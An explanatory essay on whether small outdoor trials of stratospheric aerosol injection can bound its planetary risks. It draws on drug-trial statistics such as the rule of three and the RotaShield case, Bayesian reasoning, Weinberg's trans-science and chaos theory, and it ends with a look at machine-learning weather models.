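# Can small trials bound the risks of a planet-scale intervention?

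## The question and the case of reflecting sunlight

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is the best-studied proposal for an intervention that acts on the whole planet at once. It would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, about 20 km up to cool the Earth. New medicines go through small trials before millions of people take them, but Martin Bunzl, a philosopher at Rutgers University, argued that SAI cannot be tested this way. In a passage that Naomi Klein quotes in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, he wrote that a doctor can try a vaccine on one person and put only that person at risk, but nobody can "tent off part of the atmosphere". In his view, the next step after a computer model is to try SAI on the whole planet.

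Bunzl's contrast contains two difficulties. The first is that a drug trial has particular subjects, who can agree or refuse, whereas a trial in the stratosphere might affect anyone. Mother Jones' *Rules for Planet Hackers* describes ethicists struggling to work out whom a researcher would ask for consent. The second difficulty is that there is only one Earth, which would remain a problem even if everyone agreed. Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues (2009), in *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, modelled a research programme on the stages of drug development, but conceded that many of medicine's statistical methods would not carry over. Medical researchers can start with animals and then move to many patients, leaving some untreated for comparison, but climate researchers have no equivalent of either group.

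Small trials may still be useful, but anyone who proposes one should explain which harms it could rule out, and how firmly.

### What would count as an answer

Here, an intervention is a deliberate change to a system, made to bring about a chosen result. A second-order effect is any other consequence of the intervention, usually one that arises through several causal steps. The classic early work on the subject is the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). Merton counted as a consequence only what would not have happened without the action, and he recognized that it is hard to tell which later events an action caused. He blamed surprises on ignorance, error, and people wanting the intended result so badly that they don't consider the others. He also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are necessarily bad.

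Second-order effects can be foreseen. For example, scientists have worried for decades that sulfate particles would thin the ozone layer, and a trial can include instruments to look for that. A harm that nobody has thought of is harder to detect because nobody has chosen an instrument for it.

A cautious decision-maker wants a trial to provide a bound, which is an upper limit on the probability or size of a harm, with a stated confidence and stated assumptions. Finding no problems in a trial does not by itself establish a bound. To take an invented example, a trial might show with 95% confidence that a programme will cut average summer rainfall in any monsoon region by no more than 5%, provided that the response stays proportional to the dose. That last condition is easy to overlook, but bounds for planetary interventions often depend mainly on it. If the response is not proportional, we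 may learn very little about a large dose from a precise measurement at a small one.

### From sulfur dioxide to a cooler planet

In SAI, aircraft or some other carrier would release sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather. There it oxidises to sulfuric acid, which takes up water and forms tiny droplets. The droplets scatter sunlight, sending some of it back to space instead of letting it warm the ground. Winds spread them fairly evenly around the globe from west to east and carry them gradually towards the poles. For this reason, *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls the cooling inherently global. According to Blackstock and colleagues, the droplets stay in the stratosphere for one to two years. They then sink into the lower atmosphere, where rain removes them, so maintaining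 the cooling would require continued injections.

The height at which sulfur dioxide is released matters a great deal. Industry already emits about 80 million tonnes of it a year, according to Reflective's *Sunlight reflection options*, a primer from an organisation that plans and promotes SAI research. But that gas enters the lower atmosphere, where the particles it forms wash out quickly.

Droplet size also matters, and it recurs in the argument over testing. A tonne of sulfuric acid reflects a different amount of light depending on whether it forms many small droplets or fewer large ones. According to Blackstock and colleagues, when droplets are much smaller than the wavelength of light, the light scattered per unit of mass rises with the cube of the diameter, so very small droplets scatter almost none. For droplets about as large as the wavelength or larger, it falls in inverse proportion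 to the diameter, so doubling the width halves the light each tonne scatters. The best radius is around 0.1 micrometres, or a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Droplets that collide and merge can grow past this size, which makes them scatter less light per tonne and fall out of the air sooner.

Climate scientists measure the effect of such a change on the climate as radiative forcing, a change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). The Earth holds a steady temperature when the sunlight it absorbs matches the heat it radiates to space. Extra carbon dioxide traps some of the outgoing heat, and doubling its concentration gives a forcing of about +3.7 W/m². Sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere averages about 342 W/m² over the globe, day and night, and the Earth reflects roughly 30% of it. Cancelling 3.7 W/m² therefore requires raising the reflected share by a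 little over one percentage point, from about 30% to about 31%.

That sum balances only as an average over the whole planet. Sunlight is strongest in the tropics and absent at night, while carbon dioxide traps heat around the clock, so reducing sunlight to offset carbon dioxide leaves regional differences in temperature and rain. The oceans would also keep acidifying, because the carbon dioxide would still be there. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), SAI could mask the warming but not fix it.

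In the debate over testing that began in 2010, the standard figure for how much sulfur dioxide SAI would need has been 5 million tonnes a year, equivalent to one eruption of Mount Pinatubo every four years. Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, put nearly 20 million tonnes into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the world by about 0.5 °C over the next year or two. The eruption clearly showed that the basic mechanism works, but it is a poorer guide to a programme lasting decades. The oceans cool slowly, and the cloud was gone before they could respond fully. Blackstock and colleagues estimate that if it had stayed up, the eventual cooling might have been as much as six times greater. The volcano also erupted into fairly clean air, whereas an SAI programme would keep adding gas to an existing cloud.

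The cooling per tonne is still uncertain. Reflective's *Building a field-wide plan for technical SAI research* cites a recent comparison of climate models in which each million tonnes injected per year cooled the planet by 0.07 to 0.17 °C. Cooling by 1 °C would therefore take about 6 to 14 million tonnes a year. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) uses 20 million tonnes for −2.5 W/m² and 2 °C of cooling, or 0.1 °C per million tonnes, which is within that range. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, attributes about 40% of the disagreement to how droplets form and grow. Simulations also consistently show each extra tonne adding less forcing than the one before, though they differ widely on how fast the effect fades. The National Academies cite one group whose simulations reach at most −2 W/m², not much more than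 half of what is needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, and others whose simulations go far beyond that.

Uncertainty about the intended effect also makes the side effects uncertain. Sulfate droplets absorb infrared radiation as well as reflecting sunlight, so they warm the lower stratosphere over the tropics. This warming lets more water vapour rise into the stratosphere from below. Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so it undoes part of the cooling, and an operator trying to hold a temperature target would have to inject more sulfur to compensate. The strength of this second-order effect depends on the size of the droplets, and climate models do not yet give a consistent figure for the initial warming of the stratosphere.

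### Three activities called a "test"

Much of the quarrel over whether anyone can test SAI comes from using one word for three activities.

A process experiment is an outdoor test that is too small to affect the climate and measures a single mechanism, such as how droplets grow in a plume. O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025), in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, imagine one that releases a tonne of sulfur dioxide over the polar regions, and Reflective currently plans flights that would each release about 10 tonnes. The standard scenario uses 5 million tonnes a year, 500,000 times as much as a 10-tonne flight. O'Loughlin and Visioni distinguish process experiments from what they call feasibility tests, such as finding out how high an aircraft can fly. Feasibility tests may matter a lot to an engineer, but they provide almost no information about harm.

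A sub-scale deployment is a planet-wide release, weaker than the intended one but large enough for researchers to look for its effects on climate. An example would be injecting a fifth of the planned amount every year for a decade while monitoring temperature and rainfall. Everyone on Earth would be exposed, though mildly. Full deployment is the programme run at the strength its planners think they need, and it is a "test" only in the sense that people would learn from it.

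Separating these resolves some apparent contradictions. Physics Today's *Climate geoengineering reenters media spotlight* quotes David Keith and Gernot Wagner, two Harvard researchers who were planning a balloon experiment, as insisting that it was "not a 'test' of planetary cooling". Harvard's *Adjusting Earth’s thermostat, with caution* reports the university's scientists as saying that researchers can and should test aspects of solar geoengineering without full-scale deployment. Klein holds that a release large enough to show what happens to rainfall in the Sahara or southern India would be geoengineering rather than a test of it. Keith and Wagner are talking about a process experiment, and Klein about a release big enough to change the climate. In the Harvard piece, "test" could mean either.

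Technical writers also blur the line between local and global tests. Blackstock and colleagues divide research into laboratory work, field experiments and monitored deployment. They count any intervention limited in duration, strength *or* area as a field experiment, so the category can include both a plume study over one stretch of ocean and a faint haze over the entire planet. These two experiments pose very different risks and would help researchers answer different questions.

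A process experiment can inform estimates of planetary harm only through a model. Researchers measure how droplets grow, correct the equations for droplet growth in a climate model, and run the model again to see how the monsoon changes. O'Loughlin and Visioni, who defend such experiments, accept that the experiments cannot directly address most of the large-scale uncertainties. A bound obtained this way can be no more reliable than the parts of the model that the experiment did not test.

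The serious disagreement is about sub-scale deployment. Since 2010 some climate scientists have argued that natural variation would hide the effects of any release much weaker than full deployment, and others have replied that we could learn something useful from a decade of weaker forcing. A critic writing for the Environmental Chemistry Group pointed out that nobody can contain an experiment big enough to stand out from background variability, and asked how it would differ from deployment.

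### How a harm can escape a trial

If SAI has a serious side effect, a trial might still miss it, and why it does affects what anyone could do about the problem.

The effect may be too subtle to detect. Some monsoons are naturally weak, so a modest loss of rain could be mistaken for a run of bad years. Klein argues that, for this reason, nobody could attribute a particular drought to a single year of injections. A longer record would help, at least in principle, because random variation averages out over time and a real effect does not.

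A harm may develop too slowly to show up during a trial. Blackstock and colleagues warn that some consequences could appear only well after an intervention has begun, especially in large ecological systems, which take a long time to settle into a new state. A forest that declines over forty years will look healthy at the end of a ten-year trial. More sensitive instruments might detect early signs if researchers knew which signs to look for.

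Harm may occur too far away for a small trial to detect. A release in the Arctic could conceivably alter rainfall in southern India, and a team that measures only the air around its own aircraft would not detect the change. A clinical trial would have the same problem if a drug harmed the patients' neighbours, since the investigators examine only the people they enrolled.

The harm may also be absent at small scale, which seems the hardest problem to solve. After a 10-tonne release into clean air, the droplets meet few others once the plume has thinned. A large programme would add droplets to an existing cloud, where they would collide with older ones and grow, affecting heating and ozone as well as cooling. Longer records and better instruments do not help if the small trial never produces the effect.

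These can combine. Subtle harm to a distant ecosystem that builds over decades would be among the hardest to detect.

The harm from overlooking a side effect depends on whether the effect can be reversed. Suppose a side effect costs $1 billion a year and goes unnoticed for ten years. If it stops soon after the injections do, the oversight has cost a little over $10 billion. If it is permanent, it will have cost $100 billion by the end of a century, however promptly the operators stopped once they knew. A chance of missing a harm that people would accept if the harm were temporary may therefore be much too high if it is permanent. SAI droplets fall out within a year or two, but some of their effects, such as the loss of a species, could not be undone. Stopping could also cause harm of its own. Simulations that Blackstock and colleagues cite suggest that an abrupt halt could make the planet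 warm, for a time, more than ten times as fast as it does today.

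## What a trial that finds no harm proves

A trial in which nobody is harmed can put an upper limit on the risk, but it can't show that the risk is zero. A trial with three participants would usually find no harm even if the drug were fairly dangerous. In simple cases, the upper limit takes only a few lines to work out.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one exposure, such as one patient taking a drug, causes the harm. That patient escapes with probability 1 − p. If n patients are independent of one another, they all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. When this number is very small, a clean trial would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians draw the line at luck of 1 in 20, and look for the value of p that would make a clean trial exactly that lucky:

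(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of 3,000 patients is harmed, the risk is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever a colleague reports a series of operations without complications. They recommend the rule for more than 30 patients. At 30, it gives an upper limit of 10%, compared with an exact value of 9.5%.

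The 95% means that if the true risk were 1 in 1,000 or higher, no more than one in 20 trials of this size would find no harm. It is not the probability that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, which also depends on how plausible the harm was before the trial began.

The figure 3/n is an upper limit on the risk, not a best guess. Suppose that 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them has any of ten different side effects. Each side effect has an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, and adding the ten limits gives 1 in 100 for the chance of having at least one. But the rule can also be applied directly to having at least one of the ten, which gives a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the sum is ten times too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for compounding pessimism like this, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper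 limits can backfire when people base decisions on them. A surgeon who compared only upper limits would reject a new operation with no deaths in 100 patients (a limit of 3%) in favour of an old one known to kill 2%, even with good reasons to think the new one safer.

### Counting exposures on one planet

The derivation holds only if the exposures are independent, they take place under the same conditions as later use, and the harm becomes visible before the trial ends.

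Independence can fail even in medicine. Suppose the 3,000 patients took pills from 30 batches, and a contaminated batch would sicken everyone who took it. The trial then contains only 30 independent exposures, so finding no harm limits the share of bad batches only to about 1 in 10. A planet-wide programme is like giving everyone pills from the same batch. A sub-scale deployment of SAI might expose 8 billion people, but it counts as one exposure for a harm that acts through the shared climate. With n = 1, the exact equation gives p = 0.95, so a clean result would show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of harm is below 95%.

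Counting years without a disaster does little to bound the risk. Ten such years, if independent, would bound the yearly risk at about 26%, and bounding it at 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years. Real years are not independent, because the oceans carry heat from one to the next. Climate researchers would learn more by measuring how far rainfall and temperature had shifted than by recording whether each year had a disaster, although natural variation limits how small a shift they can detect.

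Process experiments could supply a large n. After 3,000 flights of 10 tonnes each with no observed harm, the rule would give an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the risk per flight. Together, those flights would have released 30,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide, never in a single cloud. That is 0.6% of one year's supply in the standard 5-million-tonne scenario. The limit applies to the next 10-tonne flight but not to the full programme, because the conditions would be different.

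Slow harms, such as the decline of a forest over decades, break the third condition in either kind of trial.

### Why drug trials can start small

Drug developers usually test a drug on a few dozen people (phase 1), then a few hundred (phase 2), then larger groups (phase 3). According to *Premarketing Risk Assessment*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 2 trials tend to be shorter and smaller than phase 3 trials, to admit a narrower range of patients, and to measure a drug's action on the body instead of whether patients get better. Phase 3 trials are closer to ordinary use in all these respects.

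Drug regulators use the rule of three. *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), an international guideline that the FDA published, covers drugs for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions. It calls for about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious side effect, the guideline states, there is reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. By the same arithmetic, if none of the 1,500 has one, the limit is 1 in 500. Regulators do not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

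Regulators can accept this partly because of what they already know about drugs. The guideline relies on evidence that most side effects first appear within a few months, and it calls for longer or larger trials where animal studies or related drugs suggest late harm. Nobody has comparable evidence for interventions on the whole planet.

Drug developers also often test higher doses than the one they eventually sell, and the FDA regards data from those patients as highly informative about safety. So the evidence on a drug often comes from a stronger dose than the one sold, whereas small trials of SAI require extrapolating from a weaker dose to a stronger one.

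The FDA guidance also explains when a trial needs a control group. Aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, is so rare that a well-documented case is a warning sign even without untreated patients for comparison. Sudden death among people with heart disease is common enough that only a comparison can reveal an increase. Most of the climate harms people worry about, such as droughts and failed monsoons, also happen without intervention, so they are more like the sudden deaths.

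### RotaShield

Trials can miss harms even when they have separate patients and control groups. RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and US regulators approved it in August 1998. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, an account by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports the results of 27 trials of RotaShield and similar candidate vaccines. In those trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants on placebo developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which the intestine folds into itself. The difference was not statistically significant. Investigators looked for a causal link, found none, and listed the condition on the package insert as a precaution.

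Reports of the obstruction soon followed. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine and began two emergency investigations. They found that the risk of obstruction was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose, which came to one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

The trials had little chance of settling the matter. About 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before approval. At one or two extra cases per 10,000, researchers should have expected only 0.7 to 1.4 extra cases among them, and the chance of seeing none was between a quarter and a half. The vaccinated infants did have a higher rate than the placebo group, but the excess may well have been chance, since all five cases followed a second or third dose and later investigations found the greatest danger after the first.

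Merck, which was developing a rival vaccine called RotaTeq, responded with a far larger trial. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial, which enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries, half of them on placebo, and had a safety board check each new case against limits set in advance. RotaTeq passed these checks. In simulations, a vaccine as risky as RotaShield had an 85 to 91% chance of triggering an early stop, compared with 6% for a vaccine with no added risk.

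Surveillance after approval then found a smaller risk. According to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, studies in countries including the United States, Australia and Mexico documented about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants for RotaTeq and another new vaccine, Rotarix, though studies in sub-Saharan Africa found no increase. Among the roughly 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in Merck's trial, that rate would produce about 0.4 to 2 extra cases. The trial ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's, as its designers intended, but harms several times rarer were still possible.

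Such discoveries are common. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that, of 222 drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 32% had a safety event after approval, over a median of nearly 12 years. Most of these events were new warnings, and only three were withdrawals. A recent example is semaglutide, the active substance in the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. European regulators concluded in *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* that semaglutide may cause NAION, which can damage sight, in up to 1 in 10,000 users. In November 2026 the FDA required a warning on all GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes semaglutide. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) notes that the FDA still calls the risk "potential" and that its analysis of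 clinical trials contained only 15 probable cases.

Surveillance can fail too. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 on condition that its maker run a further safety study, but by the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug.

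Investigators detected RotaShield's harm quickly because it appeared within two weeks of vaccination and they could compare vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones. Fewer than 13% of the infants in the populations they studied had received the vaccine. Once the harm was found, doctors could stop giving it. An SAI programme would leave no untreated population for comparison, and its operators might have no quick way to reverse any harm they found.

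### How far a clean trial should move an opinion

The rule of three leaves out whatever people knew before the trial. Bayes' theorem puts it back in. Let h be the probability, before the trial, that an intervention causes a particular serious harm. Let w be the trial's power, the probability that it detects the harm if the harm is real. If a harmless intervention always passes, then

P(harm | clean trial) = h(1 − w) / [h(1 − w) + (1 − h)]

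If 100 of 1,000 proposed interventions are harmful, h is 10%. Trials with 20% power would detect 20 of the harmful ones and pass the other 80, along with all 900 harmless ones. Of the 980 that pass, 80 would be harmful, so passing lowers the probability of harm only from 10% to about 8%. With 90% power, only 10 harmful interventions would pass, making up about 1% of the 910 that do. In both cases, researchers would report that they found no evidence of harm in the interventions that passed.

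Merck's trial was the stronger kind. Someone who thought RotaTeq had a 10% chance of being as dangerous as RotaShield should have lowered that estimate to between 1% and 2% after RotaTeq passed, allowing for the trial's 6% rate of false alarms.

A trial with high statistical power can also narrow a disagreement about SAI. A sceptic who puts the chance of harm at 50% would lower it to 9% after a trial with 90% power finds no harm, but only to 44% after one with 20% power. People who disagreed before a weak trial would still have good reason to disagree afterwards.

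Repeating weak trials can make up for their low power if their misses are independent. Ten clean trials with 20% power each, for example, lower a 10% prior probability of harm to just over 1%. But if each trial misses the harm because the dose is too small to cause it, the power is zero every time, and even a thousand trials leave the prior unchanged. This is the problem with treating a run of successful process experiments as a safety record for SAI, though such experiments might still lower the probability of harm indirectly by improving climate models.

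Merck could calculate the power of its trial because experience with RotaShield suggested how large the risk might be and when the harm would appear. For a planetary harm that has never happened, researchers would have to get those estimates from a climate model, but they would be running the trial because they don't fully trust the model.

### Eight billion mice

High power can also require an experiment too large to run. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the standard illustration in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). High-dose experiments had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. Standards at the time allowed the public a yearly dose of around 150 millirems, about 200 times smaller. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate by 0.5%. Weinberg reported that confirming this directly would take about 8 billion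 mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%.

The numbers are so large because chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as big takes four times as many mice. Higher doses produce larger effects and so need fewer mice. Weinberg noted that a dose about 30 times larger would still need some 10 million mice, though that is nearly a thousand times fewer. This is why toxicologists test at high doses and extrapolate down.

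The estimate of risk at low doses then depends on the extrapolation from high doses. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence that the response at low doses follows the square of the dose. If that held from 30 roentgens down, the effect of 150 millirems would be 200 times smaller than if the effect were proportional to dose. Both curves pass through the same high-dose measurement, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

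Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for such questions of fact, which can be stated in the language of science but which science cannot answer. His other example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers might calculate as 1 in 10 million per year. Checking that directly would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even if none had an accident, the rule of three would give a limit of only 3 in 10 million per year. Engineers therefore add up the failure rates of tested components, but they have no proof that they have thought of every way a reactor can fail. Weinberg also noted that manufacturers build and test a full-scale prototype of a jet engine, but nobody builds a trial version of something as large as the Aswan Dam. Such a dam might last perhaps a century, so it would make little sense to wait to see where a prototype weakened.

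Weinberg thought that scientists should first answer whatever parts of such questions they can, and that adversarial hearings, with cross-examination, suited the rest. Many of his examples are unanswerable because the direct experiment costs too much, and a cheaper indirect measurement can bring such a question back into ordinary science. Supporters of process experiments hope to do this for parts of SAI.

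### A rare harm can still be a large one

A decision depends on how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is. The expected loss from a single possible harm is its probability multiplied by its size. If the probability is at most 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is at most $10 million when the damage cannot exceed $10 billion, and at most $100 billion when the damage could be as high as $100 trillion. If the damage has no upper limit, a bound on its probability does not limit the expected loss.

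A clean trial provides especially little information about the rarest and largest harms. Suppose an intervention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion loss, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $4 billion loss, a 1 in 4,000 chance of a $16 billion loss, and so on, with the probability halving and the loss quadrupling at each step. However far the list goes, the total probability stays below 1 in 500, the limit that 1,500 clean exposures would support. The expected loss is $31 million if the list stops after five steps and just over $1 billion if it stops after ten. To tell these cases apart, a trial would have to detect harms with a combined probability of about 1 in 16,500.

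Medicine mostly avoids this problem because the worst a drug can do to a patient is kill them. If a million people take a drug whose risk of death is below 1 in 1,000, the expected number of deaths is below 1,000. The deaths would also come one at a time, so doctors could stop prescribing the drug before most of them happened. A harm to the shared climate has neither safeguard. Showing that such a harm is limited requires a separate argument, perhaps from physics (there is only so much sunlight to block) or from how quickly operators could reverse the intervention.

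### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where direct testing is impossible, people turn to calculation, which can produce much smaller probabilities than any trial. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far anyone should believe them. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has really estimated P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe given that its own reasoning holds up. The probability that matters for the decision is

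P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is unsound. In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The second term is then one in a million, and the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report stated. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

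A figure of 1 in 1,000 for serious flaws is at the low end of an estimate cited by Ord and colleagues: between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals do. They divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a failure of the model. Its designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

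Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The wider reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. That argument was flawed, because nobody would be around to notice if they had. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out and repaired the argument. Their estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. So an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs P(X | ¬A) as well as P(¬A).

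That term is also the weakest part of the approach, since almost nobody knows what value to give it. Ord and colleagues admit this and work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine near Geneva. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the product P(X | ¬A) P(¬A) must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster in that event must be below 0.15%, and they thought it overbold to assume so without a further argument. A physicist could reply that 0.15% is absurdly high for a disaster with no known mechanism. The formula cannot settle that, but it shows where the two sides differ. It also shows why quoting even smaller probabilities of disaster doesn't help, since nobody can be equally sure that the argument behind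 them is sound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the danger, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40.

Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They argue that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They add that independent arguments help, because a catastrophe could then happen only if all of them were wrong. An analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three such arguments. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, as a dangerous one must. The third was that even if both of these arguments failed, the survival of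 dense stars ruled out a rapid destruction of the Earth.

Climate models don't give risk estimates anywhere near as low as one in a billion, and Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters little when the stated probability is moderately high. That holds only while the chance of a flaw is small. In an invented example, a model gives a 0.1% probability of a severe monsoon failure under SAI, but there is a 10% chance that the model is inadequate at full dose, in which case the probability of failure would be 5%. The total probability is about 0.6%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the chance that the model is inadequate. Running the same model more times would barely change the total. A process experiment that corrected how the model represents droplet growth could lower the 10%, by an amount that depends on how much of the doubt was about droplets.

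## Chaos in weather and climate, and blame for what follows a test

A disaster may follow a harmless trial, and people may blame the trial for it. Suppose researchers release 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide and a hurricane destroys a town a year later. Weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that the hurricane would probably not have struck without the release. Yet the release may not have made hurricanes more common.

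### Errors that double

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced a fluid heated from below to three equations:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x measures how fast the fluid circulates, while y and z describe temperature differences within it. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting values always lead to the same future. But Lorenz found that slightly different starting values can lead to considerably different futures.

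Small errors in such a system double at a roughly steady rate, on average. If an error starts at size e, doubles every d days and ruins the forecast at size E, then the forecast lasts

T = d × log₂(E/e)

If a forecast's error doubles every three days and the forecast fails once the error has grown 32-fold, it lasts five doublings, or 15 days. Each halving of the initial error adds three days, so cutting it to a thousandth adds about 30. Better observations get more expensive, but in this kind of chaos they always lengthen the forecast.

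### A limit that better observations cannot move

The atmosphere has eddies inside clouds and clouds inside storms, and in 1969 Lorenz proposed that forecast errors grow faster at the smaller scales. In *Predictability* (1972), the talk in which he asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, he estimated that errors double in about three days for broad weather patterns and in hours or less for details such as the positions of individual clouds. Errors in the clouds then cause errors in the broad patterns, though he called this step less firmly established.

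The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the consequence with a sum. Imagine a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms seven days ahead. Observations are perfect, so the only errors come from treating the air inside each box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes confines the errors to smaller scales. But if errors there grow twice as fast, the finer model gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the one after that less than a day:

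7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Three halvings bring the forecast to just over 13 days, and no number of further halvings would take it past 14.

Palmer chose the ratio of one half as an illustration. If each halving multiplies the extra time by r, the times add up to a limit of 7/(1 − r) days. In the standard theory of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to the two-thirds power of its width, so r is about 0.63 and the limit is about 19 days. If small eddies evolved no faster than large ones, r would be 1 and there would be no limit. The finite limit therefore depends on how much energy the atmosphere's small motions contain.

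Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that Lorenz was referring to this absolute limit on prediction when he spoke of butterflies, and that ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions is a weaker idea. Lorenz calculated that forecasters could predict individual clouds about an hour ahead, storms a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. In simulations with a modern physics-based model, the limit is 12 to 13 days, though the exact figure depends on how much error a user will tolerate.

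Whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion strictly imply such a barrier is a separate mathematical question, which Palmer connected to a then-unsolved Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has since presented a proof that smooth flow can break down in a finite time. A breakdown in some flows does not establish that ordinary weather has a forecast limit, so the evidence for the limit still comes mainly from simulations.

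Most of today's bad forecasts have larger causes than the flap of a butterfly's wings. Lorenz blamed them mainly on gaps in observing the broad weather patterns and on imperfect models. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and concluded that large-scale errors may often be what limits forecasts of regional weather. This matters for deciding which instruments to buy, but it doesn't show that small disturbances have no effect.

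### Machine-learning forecasts and the two-week limit

Machine-learning weather models offer a new way to test these ideas. They learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, and many now outperform the best physics-based models at up to about ten days. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started one of them, Pangu-Weather, from nearly identical states. It behaved much like a physics-based model when the differences between those states were about as large as today's observation errors. But when the differences were a thousand times smaller, it failed to reproduce their rapid early growth, so anyone who trusted it would conclude that weather is predictable without limit.

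Selz and Craig then tested six machine-learning models, including Pangu-Weather, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). In the physics-based model they used for comparison, reducing the initial errors below about a tenth of their current size barely improved the forecast further. None of the six reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. Some appeared to have a forecast limit, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. In two of them, the noise disappeared when the researchers ran the model on a different type of processor. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues examined four models built to generate a range of possible forecasts. Errors in all four spread to larger scales over time, but the models reproduced the fast initial growth at small scales poorly.

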